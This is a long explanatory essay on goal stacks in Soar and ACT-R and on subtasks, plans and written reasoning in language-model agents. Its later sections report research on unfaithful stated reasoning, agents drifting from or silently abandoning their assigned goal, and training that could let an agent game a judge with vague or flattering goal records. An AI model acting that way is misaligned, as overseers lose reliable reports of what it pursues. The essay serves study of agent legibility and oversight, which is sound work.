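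In 1978, during a debate about whether people think in images, Anderson argued more generally that a theory of how people represent information can't be tested separately from a theory of the processes that use it. If we change the representation, we can often change the processes so that behaviour stays the same. This applies to goals too. If we are free to adjust how long each process takes, a model that retrieves its goals can match the timing of one that works them out again.

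Modellers have tried to limit this freedom. Newell argued that a single architecture should account for many tasks, so that researchers can't invent a new memory or timing for each one. Modellers can also combine move times with errors, spoken protocols and the effects of interruptions. The combined evidence rules out many models, as it ruled out a perfect goal stack, but more than one may remain.

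A running program such as TacAir-Soar has only one actual goal stack, which modellers can print without guessing from the pilot's manoeuvres. But the programmer still chose how to divide up the task. Soar's manual gives the example of a program that stacks blocks, which a programmer could rewrite so that its operators edit a plan instead of moving the blocks. Both programs could build the same tower, and each trace would correctly describe its own program without showing that the task has to be divided that way.

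#### Reasons outside the stack

An accurate goal stack can contain only a small part of the explanation for a model's behaviour. The pilot's stack shows the choice of a defensive attack, but the comparison that led to this choice is in a rule. Soar's manual notes that programmers sometimes put part of the test for a correct answer into the rules that rank operators. The goal then looks simpler than it is, because those rules have already removed the wrong answers.

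Modellers can reply, as they do about learned rules, that anyone can look these reasons up. This is an advantage over a system whose knowledge isn't written in readable form, but looking up reasons is hard in a system as large as TacAir-Soar. Johnson reports that more than 6,000 rules fired in a typical run.

### How to measure legibility for outsiders

A good study would test whether people can predict an agent's behaviour, rather than whether they like its explanations. Researchers could recruit fighter pilots who have never used Soar and Soar programmers who have never worked on TacAir-Soar. They would show both groups recordings of simulated missions and stop each recording just before an important decision.

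Some participants would see only the recording. Others would also see the goal stack, the same stack with meaningless labels instead of names, or Debrief's explanations of the pilot's earlier decisions. All would predict the pilot's next action and what it would do if one fact were different, for example if an enemy plane had fled. The researchers could find the correct answers by running the agent with that change. They would also record how long participants took and how confident they were.

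If the stack helped only when it had meaningful names, it would be legible mostly because of the words the programmer chose. If it helped people predict the next action but not the effect of a changed fact, they would have learned what the pilot was doing but not why. The researchers could also swap the names of the offensive and defensive attacks in a few missions. Participants who failed to notice would be trusting the labels without checking them against the pilot's behaviour.

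## The case for building explicit subgoals into language-model agents

TacAir-Soar's goal stack was readable because people had written its rules and chosen its names. A language model is a neural network that learns from large amounts of text to predict how a text continues, and nobody writes its knowledge by hand. But the program that runs the model is written by people, and it can keep a goal structure, as Soar and ACT-R do.

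An agent that works for hours on software has the same problem as the parent whose car won't start. Soar's designers worked out what should open a subgoal, what should end it and what the system should keep afterwards. Agent developers have to answer the same questions, and some of their answers are already close to Soar's.

### How a language-model agent works

A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next. It knows about earlier steps only if they are in the text it receives. An agent is a program that calls the model repeatedly and acts on what it writes. Suppose the task is to fix a failing test in a piece of software:

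1. The program assembles the model's input, known as its context, from the user's request, a description of the available tools and a record of the work so far.
2. The model writes a continuation, which may contain some reasoning and a request to run the test.
3. The program recognises the request and runs the test.
4. It adds the error message to the record and calls the model again.

The loop ends when the model gives a final answer or the program reaches a limit.

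Goals can be stored in several places in this arrangement. In the simplest agents, the user's request stays in the record, and subgoals are just sentences the model wrote. The program can also keep a separate list or tree of tasks and choose which parts to include in the next context. Or it can store goals in a database for the model to search, much as an ACT-R model retrieves a suspended goal. Training may also have given the model aims that appear in none of these places, so even a carefully maintained store may be incomplete.

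In a written task store, a language model works from the same subtask description that a human reads, such as "find out why the login test fails". This is an advantage over Soar's goal stack, where the names make no difference to the program. The model may still not do what the description says.

### From production rules to language agents

In *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents*, Sumers, Yao and colleagues (2023) compared language models to the production rules used in older cognitive architectures. In its original mathematical form, a production rule rewrites one string of symbols as another. A language model also extends a string X to XY, but it assigns a probability to each possible Y. Cognitive architectures turned production rules into agents by adding memories and a procedure for choosing actions, and Sumers and colleagues proposed doing the same for language models.

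CoALA, a framework by Sumers and colleagues, gives an agent a working memory that persists between calls to the model and holds its active goals, among other things. Long-term memory has separate stores for facts, experiences and procedures. Some procedures are in the agent's code, which people can read, and others are in the model's billions of parameters, which they describe as uninterpretable. As in Soar, the agent can propose actions, evaluate them and select one in each decision cycle. If it rejects every proposal, it proposes again.

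CoALA mentions impasses only in a footnote about Soar, and it doesn't require an agent to open a subgoal when a decision fails. *Towards Open Complex Human-AI Agents Collaboration Systems for Problem Solving* (2025) notes that CoALA doesn't prescribe a formal chunking mechanism either. The same paper likens Soar's subgoaling to the way CoALA agents divide problems through multi-step reasoning. The comparison is loose because a model can reason in many steps without recording which step serves which goal.

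*The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) calls CoALA the standard reference for agent memory, but objects that CoALA has no separate rules for how long facts and experiences should last. A fact should stay until better evidence replaces it, while the memory of yesterday's conversation should usually fade. Goals need their own rule, since an agent should drop a goal once the goal is achieved or the reason for it is gone.

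In 2025, Robert Wray, James Kirk and John Laird looked for design patterns that recurred across architectures that predate today's language models, and then for the same patterns in systems that use these models to reason and act. A pattern common in the older systems but missing from the newer ones may point to a gap. Developers can therefore use the old architectures as a checklist even if they don't want to run Soar.

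*Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents* (2026) argues more generally for reusing designs that researchers have already studied. It argues that these are easier to interpret than arbitrary designs, and that researchers already know which kinds of problem many of them suit. The paper says that letting language models design agents automatically could sacrifice both advantages. This is a fair argument if the aim is to make agents easy to interpret, but an automatic search might find agents that perform better, so the case for reusing studied designs is stronger if they also improve results.

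### Language models joined to Soar and ACT-R

Some researchers have kept the old architecture and connected a language model to it. This helps with a serious practical weakness of systems like Soar, the need for people to write so many of the rules.

In *Bootstrapping Cognitive Agents with a Large Language Model* (2024), a language model writes production rules for kitchen tasks. It has to write general rules only once, because the architecture matches them to each new kitchen. In new environments, the agent therefore used far fewer tokens, the units of text a model processes, than an agent that queried the model for every action. In 2025, Yuan and colleagues used language models to write Soar rules from ordinary language, with a success rate of over 86% on benchmark tasks, according to *Cognitive Architectures*, a page of an online survey of language-model agents.

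Other projects divide the work differently. The system in *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) leaves planning to a Soar agent and uses a language model largely to translate between people's words and Soar's symbols. *Cognitive LLMs* (2024) instead builds a neural representation of an ACT-R model into a language model that makes manufacturing decisions, with the aim of making those decisions more like a person's and easier to explain. But a reader can't inspect that representation directly, as they can ACT-R's goal buffer.

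CogRec, which recommends films and local businesses, makes the fullest use of impasses. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *CogRec*, put Soar in charge of decisions and let it consult a language model when it is stuck:

1. One rule favours *Dune* because of its genre, and another favours *The Godfather* because of its rating. Nothing ranks the two, so Soar reaches a tie.
2. A converter turns the contents of working memory into a written question. It gives the user's tastes and viewing history, the current goal, the candidates and the reason for the impasse.
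3. The model chooses a film and lists its reasons in a fixed format.
4. A second converter turns the reasons into conditions and the choice into an action.
5. Soar generalises these into a learned rule, so that it can handle similar cases without asking the model.

In another example, the model recommends *Blade Runner 2049* because the user likes cyberpunk and the film is cyberpunk. The learned rule proposes any candidate in a genre the user prefers.

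A person can read this rule, and it came from a real impasse, but its conditions are the reasons given in the model's output. Soar can trace what led to a result in its own substates, but it can't trace what led to a choice inside a language model. If the film's fame actually led to the choice, the rule leaves that out.

A simpler weakness is that the rule, at least in the shortened form Hu and colleagues print, doesn't rank the films it proposes. If two candidates belong to genres the user likes, it proposes both, and Soar can reach another tie impasse. Hu and colleagues report more accurate recommendations on three public datasets, but those results wouldn't reveal either problem.

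### Agents that open and close their own subtasks

Most developers have no Soar program to connect, so some have added subtasks to ordinary agents. Their immediate reason was that an agent's record grows with every step. Models use information less reliably when the context is very long, and longer contexts cost more.

Sun, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Long-Horizon LLM Agent via Context-Folding*, gave a model two extra tools. With the branch tool, the model starts a subtask by writing a short description and detailed instructions, then works on it with the earlier context still available. With the return tool, it ends the subtask and reports the outcome in a message. The program then folds the branch by removing the intermediate steps from the context and keeping the message. In one search for a research publication, folding four branches reduced the context from 107,000 tokens to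 6,000.

*Spine* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) allows nested subtasks, whereas Sun and colleagues didn't let the model open a branch inside another branch. In one example, an agent is moving a program called Nushell to a new version. While updating one component, it opens a subtask to check whether the changed code compiles. It closes the subtask with the result "targeted crates compile" (a crate is a unit of code), and the compiler's output is removed from the context. The agent then continues the update. Spine keeps the details in a tree of tasks that also records how the subtasks are nested.

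The table compares these subtasks with Soar's substates.

| | Soar | Context folding | Spine |
|---|---|---|---|
| What opens the subtask | The architecture, when a decision fails | The model, with a tool call | The model, with a command |
| What it starts with | The type of impasse and a link to the state above | The model's instructions and the earlier context | The model's task description and the context of unfinished tasks |
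| Possible depth | Many levels | One level | Many levels |
| What it passes up | Anything a rule attaches to a higher state | A message | A message |
| What ends it | A decision becomes possible higher up | The model calls the return tool | The model closes it |
| What happens to the details | Soar deletes them | They leave the context | They leave the context but stay in the tree |
| What the agent learns from it | A rule | No rule | No rule |

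Soar's architecture ends a substate itself, whereas these agents rely on the model to detect that a subtask is over. Sun and colleagues found that their model often failed to detect this and continued with later work in the same branch.

They trained the model with reinforcement learning to correct this. The model lost reward if a second model judged that a branch had gone beyond its subtask, or if it did too much lengthy work outside branches. On coding tasks, this raised the proportion of branches that stayed within their subtask from 47% to 75%, while reinforcement learning without these penalties lowered it to 42%. Even after training with the penalties, a branch's description would often give a reader an incomplete idea of what the agent did there.

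Closing a subtask also doesn't undo its effects. If the agent edits a file during a subtask and doesn't mention the edit in its message, its context has no record of the change when it returns to the parent task. A Soar agent usually tries out a move in a substate on an internal copy, though a robot can also move its arm from a substate.

#### Benchmark gains

*Folio* (2026) also compares two versions of an agent that differ only in how they manage context. One version folds the history of earlier tasks in a long session. The table shows its results alongside those of the two agents that open subtasks.

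| Source and test | Comparison agent | Agent with folding or subtasks |
|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues, 150 search questions | 54.0% correct | 62.0% correct |
| Sun and colleagues, 500 coding problems | 57.4% solved | 58.0% solved |
| Xiang and colleagues, 98 software milestones | 14 completed | 19 completed |
| Xiang and colleagues, rebuilding 50 programs | 62.6% of tests passed, on average | 73.4% of tests passed, on average |
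| *Folio*, 75 tasks | 54 solved | 66 solved |

In the first two rows, both agents were trained with reinforcement learning. The long-context comparison agent could keep up to 327,000 tokens of its record in context, while the folding agent's context held at most about 33,000 at a time. The folding agent clearly did better on the search questions but solved only three more of the 500 coding problems. Before training, it did worse than the long-context agent on both tests, so for that model the tools alone weren't enough to give it an advantage.

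Xiang and colleagues added Spine to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and got their gains without special training. With the model GPT-5.6 Sol, Spine also cut the cost of the milestone test from $681 to $461, though it raised the cost of rebuilding the programs by about 5%.

Xiang and colleagues' comparisons suggest that the goal structure itself helps these agents, beyond the benefit of a shorter context. A method that shortened the record without marking subtasks completed 12 milestones, fewer than unmodified Codex. In one run, the agent inspected nine files, then reread parts of seven after a summary replaced the details. An untrained, one-level version of context folding completed 13 milestones. Giving every subtask to a separate agent worked nearly as well as Spine, with 17 milestones, but cost $1,750.

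These differences are small, and the milestones come from only seven software projects. Xiang and colleagues also ran their own versions of the rival methods within Codex. But the results support the view of Soar's designers that it helps to keep the details of unfinished tasks and only the results of finished ones. The *Folio* result is good evidence for folding old history, but it doesn't isolate the effect of nested subgoals.

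### How much of Soar's chain has carried over

Fan and Lan (2026), in *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents*, compared the mechanisms of ten older architectures with those of eight general agent frameworks and 42 more specialised systems. They included work available by 26 July 2026. Labels such as "memory" and "planning" hide large differences, so Fan and Lan asked what information each mechanism uses, what triggers it, what it changes and whether the outcome affects later decisions.

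They gave each match two codes. The E code describes how the new mechanism relates to the old one:

- E1: the newer work explicitly credits the older architecture.
- E2: the newer system has a corresponding structure and way of controlling behaviour.
- E3: it handles a similar problem with a different internal organisation.
- E4: the structures look alike, but there is no evidence that one came from the other.

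The D code describes how fully the newer system implements the mechanism:

| Code | What the newer system has |
|---|---|
| D0 | A similar idea or label |
| D1 | An operation with a similar role that the agent can call |
| D2 | Explicit information and components that correspond to the old ones |
| D3 | A trigger that automatically carries out the mechanism's control step |
| D4 | Control that changes with experience |

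Many frameworks can save a checkpoint from which an agent can later resume. Fan and Lan rate this D2 against Soar's substates. To reach D3, a framework would need a particular type of failure to open a separate workspace, with rules for what that workspace returns. The codes are independent, because developers can credit Soar but copy little of it, or build something very similar without drawing on it.

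Fan and Lan found parts of Soar's chain in different systems:

| Part of the chain | Closest systems | Code | How they work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The type of failure determines the response | PALADIN, AgentDebugX | E3, D3 | PALADIN classifies tool errors and looks up a way to recover. AgentDebugX diagnoses a failure, repairs it and runs the task again |
| A protected workspace | Shepherd | E2, D3 | It can copy an earlier point in a run and try something else there without destroying the original |
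| Learning from a difficulty | AgentHER, Reflexion | E3, D4 | AgentHER turns failed attempts into training data. Reflexion gives the model written feedback for its next attempt |

None of the reviewed systems connects all four parts of Soar's process: a typed impasse, a protected substate, a result that fits the failed decision, and a learned rule limited to the conditions that justified that result.

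The combination matters because each part makes the next one safer. Fan and Lan point out that an agent may change its surroundings during a recovery before its diagnosis is confirmed, and that it may learn a lesson without learning when the lesson applies. An agent that once fixed a failing test by reinstalling a package might learn to reinstall packages whenever a test fails. Overgeneral rules in Soar have the same fault. Sumers and colleagues similarly worried that agents that rewrite their own procedures could introduce bugs or subvert their designers' intentions.

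One person assigned the review's codes, and Fan and Lan call them provisional until a second person has independently coded the strongest cases. The codes describe the deepest example they found of each mechanism, so they don't show how common that mechanism is. Fan and Lan also don't claim to have found every relevant system.

Their list leaves out context folding and CogRec, and Spine appeared after their cut-off date. Context folding and Spine don't overturn the finding, since in both the model can open a subtask for any reason and return any message. CogRec comes closer to overturning it because it runs on Soar, so it has typed impasses and stores learned rules. But it lacks the last link, because nothing checks that the model's stated reasons were the ones that justified its choice.

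Fan and Lan looked for counterexamples. They started with six combinations of mechanisms that seemed to be missing from current agents, and removed one when they found that GraSP already had it. They propose testing whether completing Soar's chain improves an agent by comparing an agent that has the whole chain with one that only retries after a failure. If retrying works as well, or if the learned rules do harm, developers should reject the chain.

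### What could replace an impasse

The first link is the hardest to copy. Soar's decision procedure fails visibly when knowledge is missing, whereas a language model spreads probability over possible continuations and the program picks one. If the model has no information about which of five files contains a fault, it may still name one, and its answer can look just like one based on knowledge. An agent that always accepts the model's next step is like a Soar program whose rules mark every operator as indifferent.

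A model can also write that it is unsure, or open a subtask to find out more, but it must first detect that it lacks knowledge. Context folding and Spine both depend on the model's judgement for this, whereas Soar's architecture detects a tie automatically.

#### Measured uncertainty

One substitute is to measure how uncertain the model is. KnowNo, which Allen Ren and colleagues developed for robots in 2023, works much like a tie impasse. The language model suggests several next actions and scores them, and the program keeps those that score above a threshold. If only one remains, the robot carries it out, and if several remain, it asks a person. For example, a robot told to put "the bowl" in the microwave asks for help if it sees both a metal bowl and a plastic one.

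Ren and colleagues set the threshold using example tasks with known answers, so that the remaining actions include a correct one at a chosen rate, such as 85% of the time. In experiments, the robots met their targets with less human help than simpler methods needed. But the chosen rate is guaranteed only if new tasks resemble the examples. A model can also give a single wrong action a high score, just as a bad rule can lead Soar to the wrong operator without an impasse.

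Fan and Lan list other agents that use uncertainty to choose what to do next. UALA and Calibrate-Then-Act use it to decide, for example, whether to call a tool, explore further or stop. Utility-Guided Agent Orchestration weighs the expected gain from another step against the resources it would use. Nobody has calibrated its measure of uncertainty against how often the model is right.

#### Failed checks

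An agent can also wait for something to go wrong. PALADIN and AgentDebugX respond to errors. GraSP gives each step conditions that must hold before and after it. If a check fails, GraSP first tries a limited repair. If that doesn't work, it makes a new plan or lets the model choose its actions one at a time.

A failed check is as visible as an impasse, and it can also reveal a mistake the agent made confidently, which an impasse can't. But a check on the outcome comes after the action, which may be too late if the agent has deleted a file or sent a message. It also works only where someone has written a suitable test, and code can compile and pass every test without doing what the user wanted.

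#### How well the substitutes work

Fan and Lan explain how these triggers work but give no success rates, and the systems they review perform different tasks, so their review can't show which trigger best detects missing knowledge. The benchmark gains from context folding and Spine don't show this either, because neither agent has such a trigger.

Researchers could test the triggers directly by removing a necessary piece of information from some tasks, leaving others intact, and counting how often each trigger fired in both cases. False alarms matter too, because an agent with a very cautious threshold would keep asking for help with steps it could manage. Fan and Lan list excessive abstention among the ways uncertainty-based control could fail.

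## Whether a stated subgoal is the one a learned system follows

Opening a subtask at the right moment makes an agent easier to understand only if the agent then pursues the subtask it wrote down. In Soar, we can check this by searching for rules that test the subgoal in working memory, because a subgoal that no rule tests has no effect. For example, if the rules that close a robot's gripper test for the pick-up operator, replacing that operator changes what the gripper does.

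Unlike Soar and ACT-R, a language model has no production rules to search. Suppose an agent's task list contains "find out why the login test fails". The network processes those words together with the user's request, the code and the error messages, any of which can affect the next action. Habits the model acquired in training can also affect it, though they appear nowhere in the text. The agent might open the login code because of the task list, because the error message names that file, or because it usually opens such files first, and the task list would look the same in each case.

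The best reply is that the model has to rely partly on what it has written when a task is too long to work out afresh at every call. The model keeps nothing between calls, so an agent that traces the fault to the session code on its tenth call can use that conclusion on its five-hundredth only if the text still contains it or the model can work it out again.

This is a good argument, but it doesn't show that the agent relies on the written subgoal. The agent could instead reconstruct its subgoal from half-edited files and test results, just as people solving the Tower of Hanoi can reconstruct a forgotten subgoal by looking at the board. To find out what an agent relies on, researchers have to change the written subgoal and observe what the agent does.

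### Editing a model's own written steps

*How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) distinguishes two tests of whether written reasoning is faithful, and reasoning can pass one and fail the other. The first checks whether the steps are consistent with the answer. The second changes a step and checks whether the answer changes with it. Only the second test can show whether the steps produced the answer or merely fit it.

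*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) applied both tests to 12 language models, using tasks in which the written steps fully determine the answer. In one task, the model marks a student's chemistry answer by judging each item in a marking scheme true or false, and the mark depends only on those judgements. The researchers changed some of the judgements and asked for the mark again. A model that relied on its written judgements would give the mark that followed from the changed ones.

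The table shows the results for the largest model, Qwen3-235B.

| Task | What the model writes first | Answer fits the original steps | Answer fits both the original and the edited steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemistry answers | True or false for each item | 83% | 70% |
| Checking a claim | Answers to yes-or-no questions | 45% | 10% |
| Checking a statement against a table | A database query | 66% | 56% |
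| Predicting a program's output | The value of each variable, step by step | 74% | 16% |

The gap between the last two columns was widest on the programming task, probably because the model could work out the output directly from the program, without its written steps. Within the Qwen family, the gap on this task grew from 13 percentage points for the smallest model to 58 for the largest. A more capable model may rely less on its written steps when it can solve the task without them.

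The gap almost disappeared, falling below three percentage points in most cases, when the models had to pass their written steps to a separate program that calculated the answer. The program works like a Soar rule here because it can't produce an answer without testing the written structure. This is good evidence for keeping goals in a store outside the network, provided that code acts on them. But adding up marks is much simpler than pursuing a subgoal. No ordinary program can turn "find out why the login test fails" into a series of actions, so a language model has to interpret that entry, which again leaves open whether the model follows the stated subgoal.

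#### Harder tasks

If the reply about long tasks is right, changing a written step should matter more when the model can't easily do without it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, tested this on questions that a model had answered correctly. They put a mistake into one step of the model's reasoning, deleted everything after that step, and made the model continue. The table shows their results for Gemma-2-9B, a small model, from 21,238 continuations.

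| Questions | Normal accuracy | Wrong answers after the planted mistake |
|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

The mathematics questions had mistakes in numbers or operations, while the others had misleading statements, so the type of mistake could have caused the difference. Jia and Mu therefore tried both types on easy and hard questions. They found that difficulty mattered more than the type of mistake. Misleading statements led to wrong answers in 6.5% of cases on school mathematics, whereas wrong numbers did so in 64.5% of cases on a hard arithmetic test.

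This supports the reply, with some reservations. Even on the hard questions, the model usually recovered or ignored the mistake. Human annotators judged that many of the wrong answers in one subset of these questions didn't come from the planted step. A model that can't solve a problem easily may also be bad at noticing mistakes, so it might follow a wrong step it didn't need. The questions were also short, while the argument about long tasks concerns work over hundreds of calls, where the model has much more text to rely on besides its plan.

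#### Choosing a move in a grid

In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied gpt-oss-20b on a task where it had to move through a small grid, collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The model wrote out its reasoning before each move. They combined the grid from one decision with the beginning of the reasoning from another decision, which had led to a different move. The model gave the move that matched the inserted reasoning a probability of 60–67%, and the move it had originally made in that grid only 13–17%.

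Okcu and colleagues added a sentence saying that the model's second-choice move was correct, then made the model choose immediately. The model always switched if it had given its original move a probability below 70%, and it switched in 62.5% of cases even when that probability was at least 95%. A neutral sentence changed the choice in fewer than 10% of cases.

The written reasoning therefore had a strong effect on this agent, perhaps because the agent couldn't identify the right move immediately. It also had to choose right after the added sentence, so it had no opportunity to reconsider.

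But someone reading the same text would often learn of a decision only after the model had made it. When Okcu and colleagues interrupted the model and made it choose, it had typically settled on its final move about halfway through its reasoning. Where the text also announced a choice, the model had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. Text can therefore control a decision without stating it at the time, so reading the text may not reveal an agent's current subgoal, even if editing it reliably changes what the agent does.

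### Changing the plan an agent has to follow

Coding agents often get a plan as part of their instructions. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) changed these plans and analysed 21,120 runs by agents using four language models. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and check the patch.

Without a plan, agents using GPT-5 mini and Devstral-small still went through many of these phases. When the plan left out only the reproduction phase, they often reproduced the bug anyway, though less consistently than with no plan. When the plan moved reproduction after patching, Devstral-small kept to the usual order. These models had evidently learned a way of working that they sometimes followed instead of the written plan.

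An agent can also seem to follow a plan when it is following its own routine. Under the reordered plan, DeepSeek-V3 often went straight from finding the code to patching it, but it mostly did the same with no plan. Comparing only the plan with the actions would have overstated the plan's effect.

All four models solved fewer problems without a plan, and solved more when the program repeated the plan every five steps. A plan in the instructions is therefore useful advice, but these experiments don't support treating it as a record of the agent's goals. Newer models may follow plans more closely, but that alone wouldn't show whether the plan or a learned routine produced the behavior.

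Mehta and Datta (2026), in *Plans Fade Fast*, measured how a plan affects the internal activity of Llama-3.1-70B. They had the model write a plan for household tasks in a text-based simulation. Then they replayed the same actions with and without the exchange that contained the plan, and compared the model's internal activity before each action. On a scale where 0 means the two patterns point in the same direction, the average difference fell from 0.453 before the first action after the plan to 0.110 before the second.

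This might mean that the model soon stops using its plan, but Mehta and Datta do not conclude that, because the model's comments on its own actions can repeat parts of the plan, and both replays included those comments. The two histories also differed in length. In a small test with another model, Qwen3, the difference grew over time instead of shrinking.

Mehta and Datta's test of success rates is more useful to developers. The agent succeeded in 56.7% of runs when it kept its full history. The rate was 22.0% when it kept only its instructions and the four latest messages, and 20.7% when it kept the plan as well. Mehta and Datta didn't have the detailed records needed to calculate the uncertainty in these figures, but keeping the plan clearly didn't make up for losing the rest of the history. A plan doesn't record what the agent has already found or moved. This fits the objection that much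 of the agent's performance depends on text other than the stated goal.

### Plans inside trained networks

A network may not follow the goal it writes down, so researchers could try to read the goal from its internal activity. They usually train a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts a chosen piece of information from that activity. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but as with Botvinick and Plaut's coffee-making network, researchers have to change the activity to find out whether it affects behaviour.

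Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, did both with an agent that plays Sokoban. In this puzzle, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent was a recurrent network that had learned from rewards and had no built-in planner.

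For each square, the probes predicted whether the player would later step onto it and from which direction, and whether a box would leave it and in which direction. Together, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes became more accurate when the agent had extra time to compute before its first move, and sometimes changed when a route turned out to be blocked.

Bush and colleagues then designed levels with a short route and a long one, where the agent normally took the short route. They altered the agent's internal activity so that it represented the short route as unused and the first step of the long route as planned. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level using the long route, compared with alterations of similar size based on random probes.

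| Layer of the network | Player's route changed | Same, with random probes | Box's route changed | Same, with random probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the decoded plan helped to cause the agent's moves. Other research on Sokoban networks also supports this conclusion. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) tests probes on hard levels that an agent can't solve by always taking the move that looks best at the time. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) reads the plan directly from parts of the network, without training probes.

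The decoded plan consists of directions on squares. Each box's delivery could be read as a subgoal, but the plan has no links, of the kind a goal stack has, showing that one delivery serves another. Sokoban is also an unusually favourable case because the network's internal layout matches the board, so researchers know where to look for information about each square. They also had to decide in advance what to probe for.

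The evidence from transformers, the networks behind most language models, is weaker. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) trains one on recorded behaviour in a grid world. The recordings don't label the subgoals, but probes can predict the current one from the network's activity, with accuracy rising from 30% to about 50% around the middle layers. The subgoals belong to whatever produced the recordings, so this result shows that a network can represent the subgoals behind behaviour it is trained on, but not that it would use them to choose its own actions.

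Okcu and colleagues also tried to control their grid agent by altering activity in a part of the network from which they could predict fairly well how settled the model was on a move. Adding a pattern associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, no more often than adding a random pattern. Replacing all the activity over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced the intended move in 20.8% of cases. Other alterations might work better, but for this agent, changing the text was much more effective.

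Researchers can therefore read goals from inside the network of at least one small agent, though its plan is fairly flat. None of these studies found a goal hierarchy that researchers could both read and change in a language model.

### Agents that drift from their goal

A goal record can also become misleading if the agent gradually starts to pursue something else. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested for this by having language models manage a simulated investment fund. In one version, the main goal was to reduce the emissions of the companies in the fund, but the agent first had to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size. It then had to return to the main goal, much as a system with a goal stack returns to the parent goal when it pops a subgoal.

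Most of the models had trouble returning to their original goal after the temporary phase. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after pursuing profit for 16 steps, and it drifted more when the temporary phase was longer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet always bought the right stocks after the switch, but it sometimes failed to sell all the old ones. When the researchers replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, the models drifted much less. This suggests that the agents were mainly continuing a pattern of behaviour in their context, rather than losing a goal because it was far back in the text.

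Asking the agents about their goals at the end of each run was informative in this experiment, because the models that had drifted more were more likely to name the wrong goal.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the experiment with newer models and got different results. They scored drift from 0 to 1, so an agent with a quarter of its money in the wrong stocks scored 0.25. Apart from minor fluctuations, the newer models showed no drift over 30 steps, even when messages from clients and colleagues pushed them towards the other goal. But several of them drifted when they took over from GPT-4o mini after it had already drifted.

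In the hardest version, the newer models took over after GPT-4o mini had completed a 32-step temporary phase and ten further steps. Only GPT-5.1 consistently returned to the correct goal within ten steps. Most of the others identified the right goal and put new money into the right stocks, but kept the wrong ones they had inherited. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the instructions covered existing holdings too. It could also be a failure to reverse the effects of an earlier goal, which a stack wouldn't prevent because popping a goal leaves its effects in place. Either way, an accurate statement of the goal would have misled a reader about what the agent was doing with its money.

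Current agents seem to drift from their task only rarely in ordinary work. *3D GameDev Arena* (2026) has coding agents build 3D browser games in runs that last hours and often involve about a thousand model calls. A language model judged that 96% to 100% of sampled actions still served the task. On large tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its initial plan less closely towards the end of a run, with 91.4% of its actions in the last quarter matching the plan. But nearly all the others still served the task, often because someone had approved additions after the agent wrote the plan.

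These results weaken the case for using a goal store to stop agents forgetting what they are doing. They also support keeping the store up to date, because an old plan can misdescribe an agent that is still pursuing the right goal. However, the judge assessed only whether each action fitted the goal, so the results don't show whether the recorded goal caused the action.

Long runs can still fail for reasons that have little to do with forgetting. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, describes a test in which agents ran a simulated vending-machine business. Every model went off track in some runs and rarely recovered, but these failures showed no clear connection with how full the model's context was.

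#### A plan that code carries out

Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, tried to prevent drift by having an ordinary program manage the agent's goals. The language model can propose goals and hypotheses, but the program decides which to accept, stores them and turns them into a plan. The agent never abandoned the stored plan when it was in use, but without it the agent departed from the plan at essentially every step that Arjmandi could score.

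The difference is less impressive than it sounds, because the runs without a stored plan were scored against a plan the agent had never seen. The program calculated the plan that the full system would have followed, didn't show it to the agent, and still counted the agent as abandoning it. The result also comes from two or three runs of one game in each condition, and the agents didn't complete a single level in 52 runs across the project. The experiment shows that a plan carried out by code can determine what an agent does, but not that the agent does anything useful as a result.

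A system that enforces a plan also needs a way to reconsider it. Fan and Lan point to an older family of systems, belief-desire-intention architectures, which keep a commitment until a specified condition makes them reconsider. Without such a condition, a goal store could keep an agent pursuing a goal after the reason for it no longer held, as Soar's old substates sometimes did.

### What training can do to visible goals

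Developers could try to make written goals more faithful by rewarding agents for them, but the result depends on what the reward measures. Suppose a judge rewards an agent when its task list matches its actions. The agent can earn the reward by doing what it wrote, but also by writing entries vague enough to fit almost any action, or by choosing its actions as before and describing them in terms the judge favors. Strong pressure on how goals look could therefore make the record tidier but less informative. Soar's descriptions of impasses don't have this problem, because the architecture writes them and learning can't change how it does so.

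Somov and colleagues found that training can make a model's answers match its stated steps more often without making those steps more faithful. They trained two models to prefer answers that followed edited steps. This worked well for Qwen-3 8B on the chemistry task, where the share of cases in which its answers both matched the original steps and followed the edited ones rose from 52% to 73%. When the same model checked claims, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, and the share of answers that matched its original steps rose from 72% to 93%, but the share that also followed the edited steps went from 31% to 29%. Someone who checked only whether the steps matched the answers would have wrongly concluded that training had made the steps much more faithful.

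Training for correct answers can also weaken the connection between a model's written steps and its answers. Jia and Mu found that a model trained for reasoning, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, was less likely to follow a planted mistake. This makes its answers more reliable, but each written step constrains them less. Neither experiment rewarded or penalised the content of an agent's goals, so they illustrate how doing so could go wrong but don't measure how often it does.

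### An experiment for a particular agent

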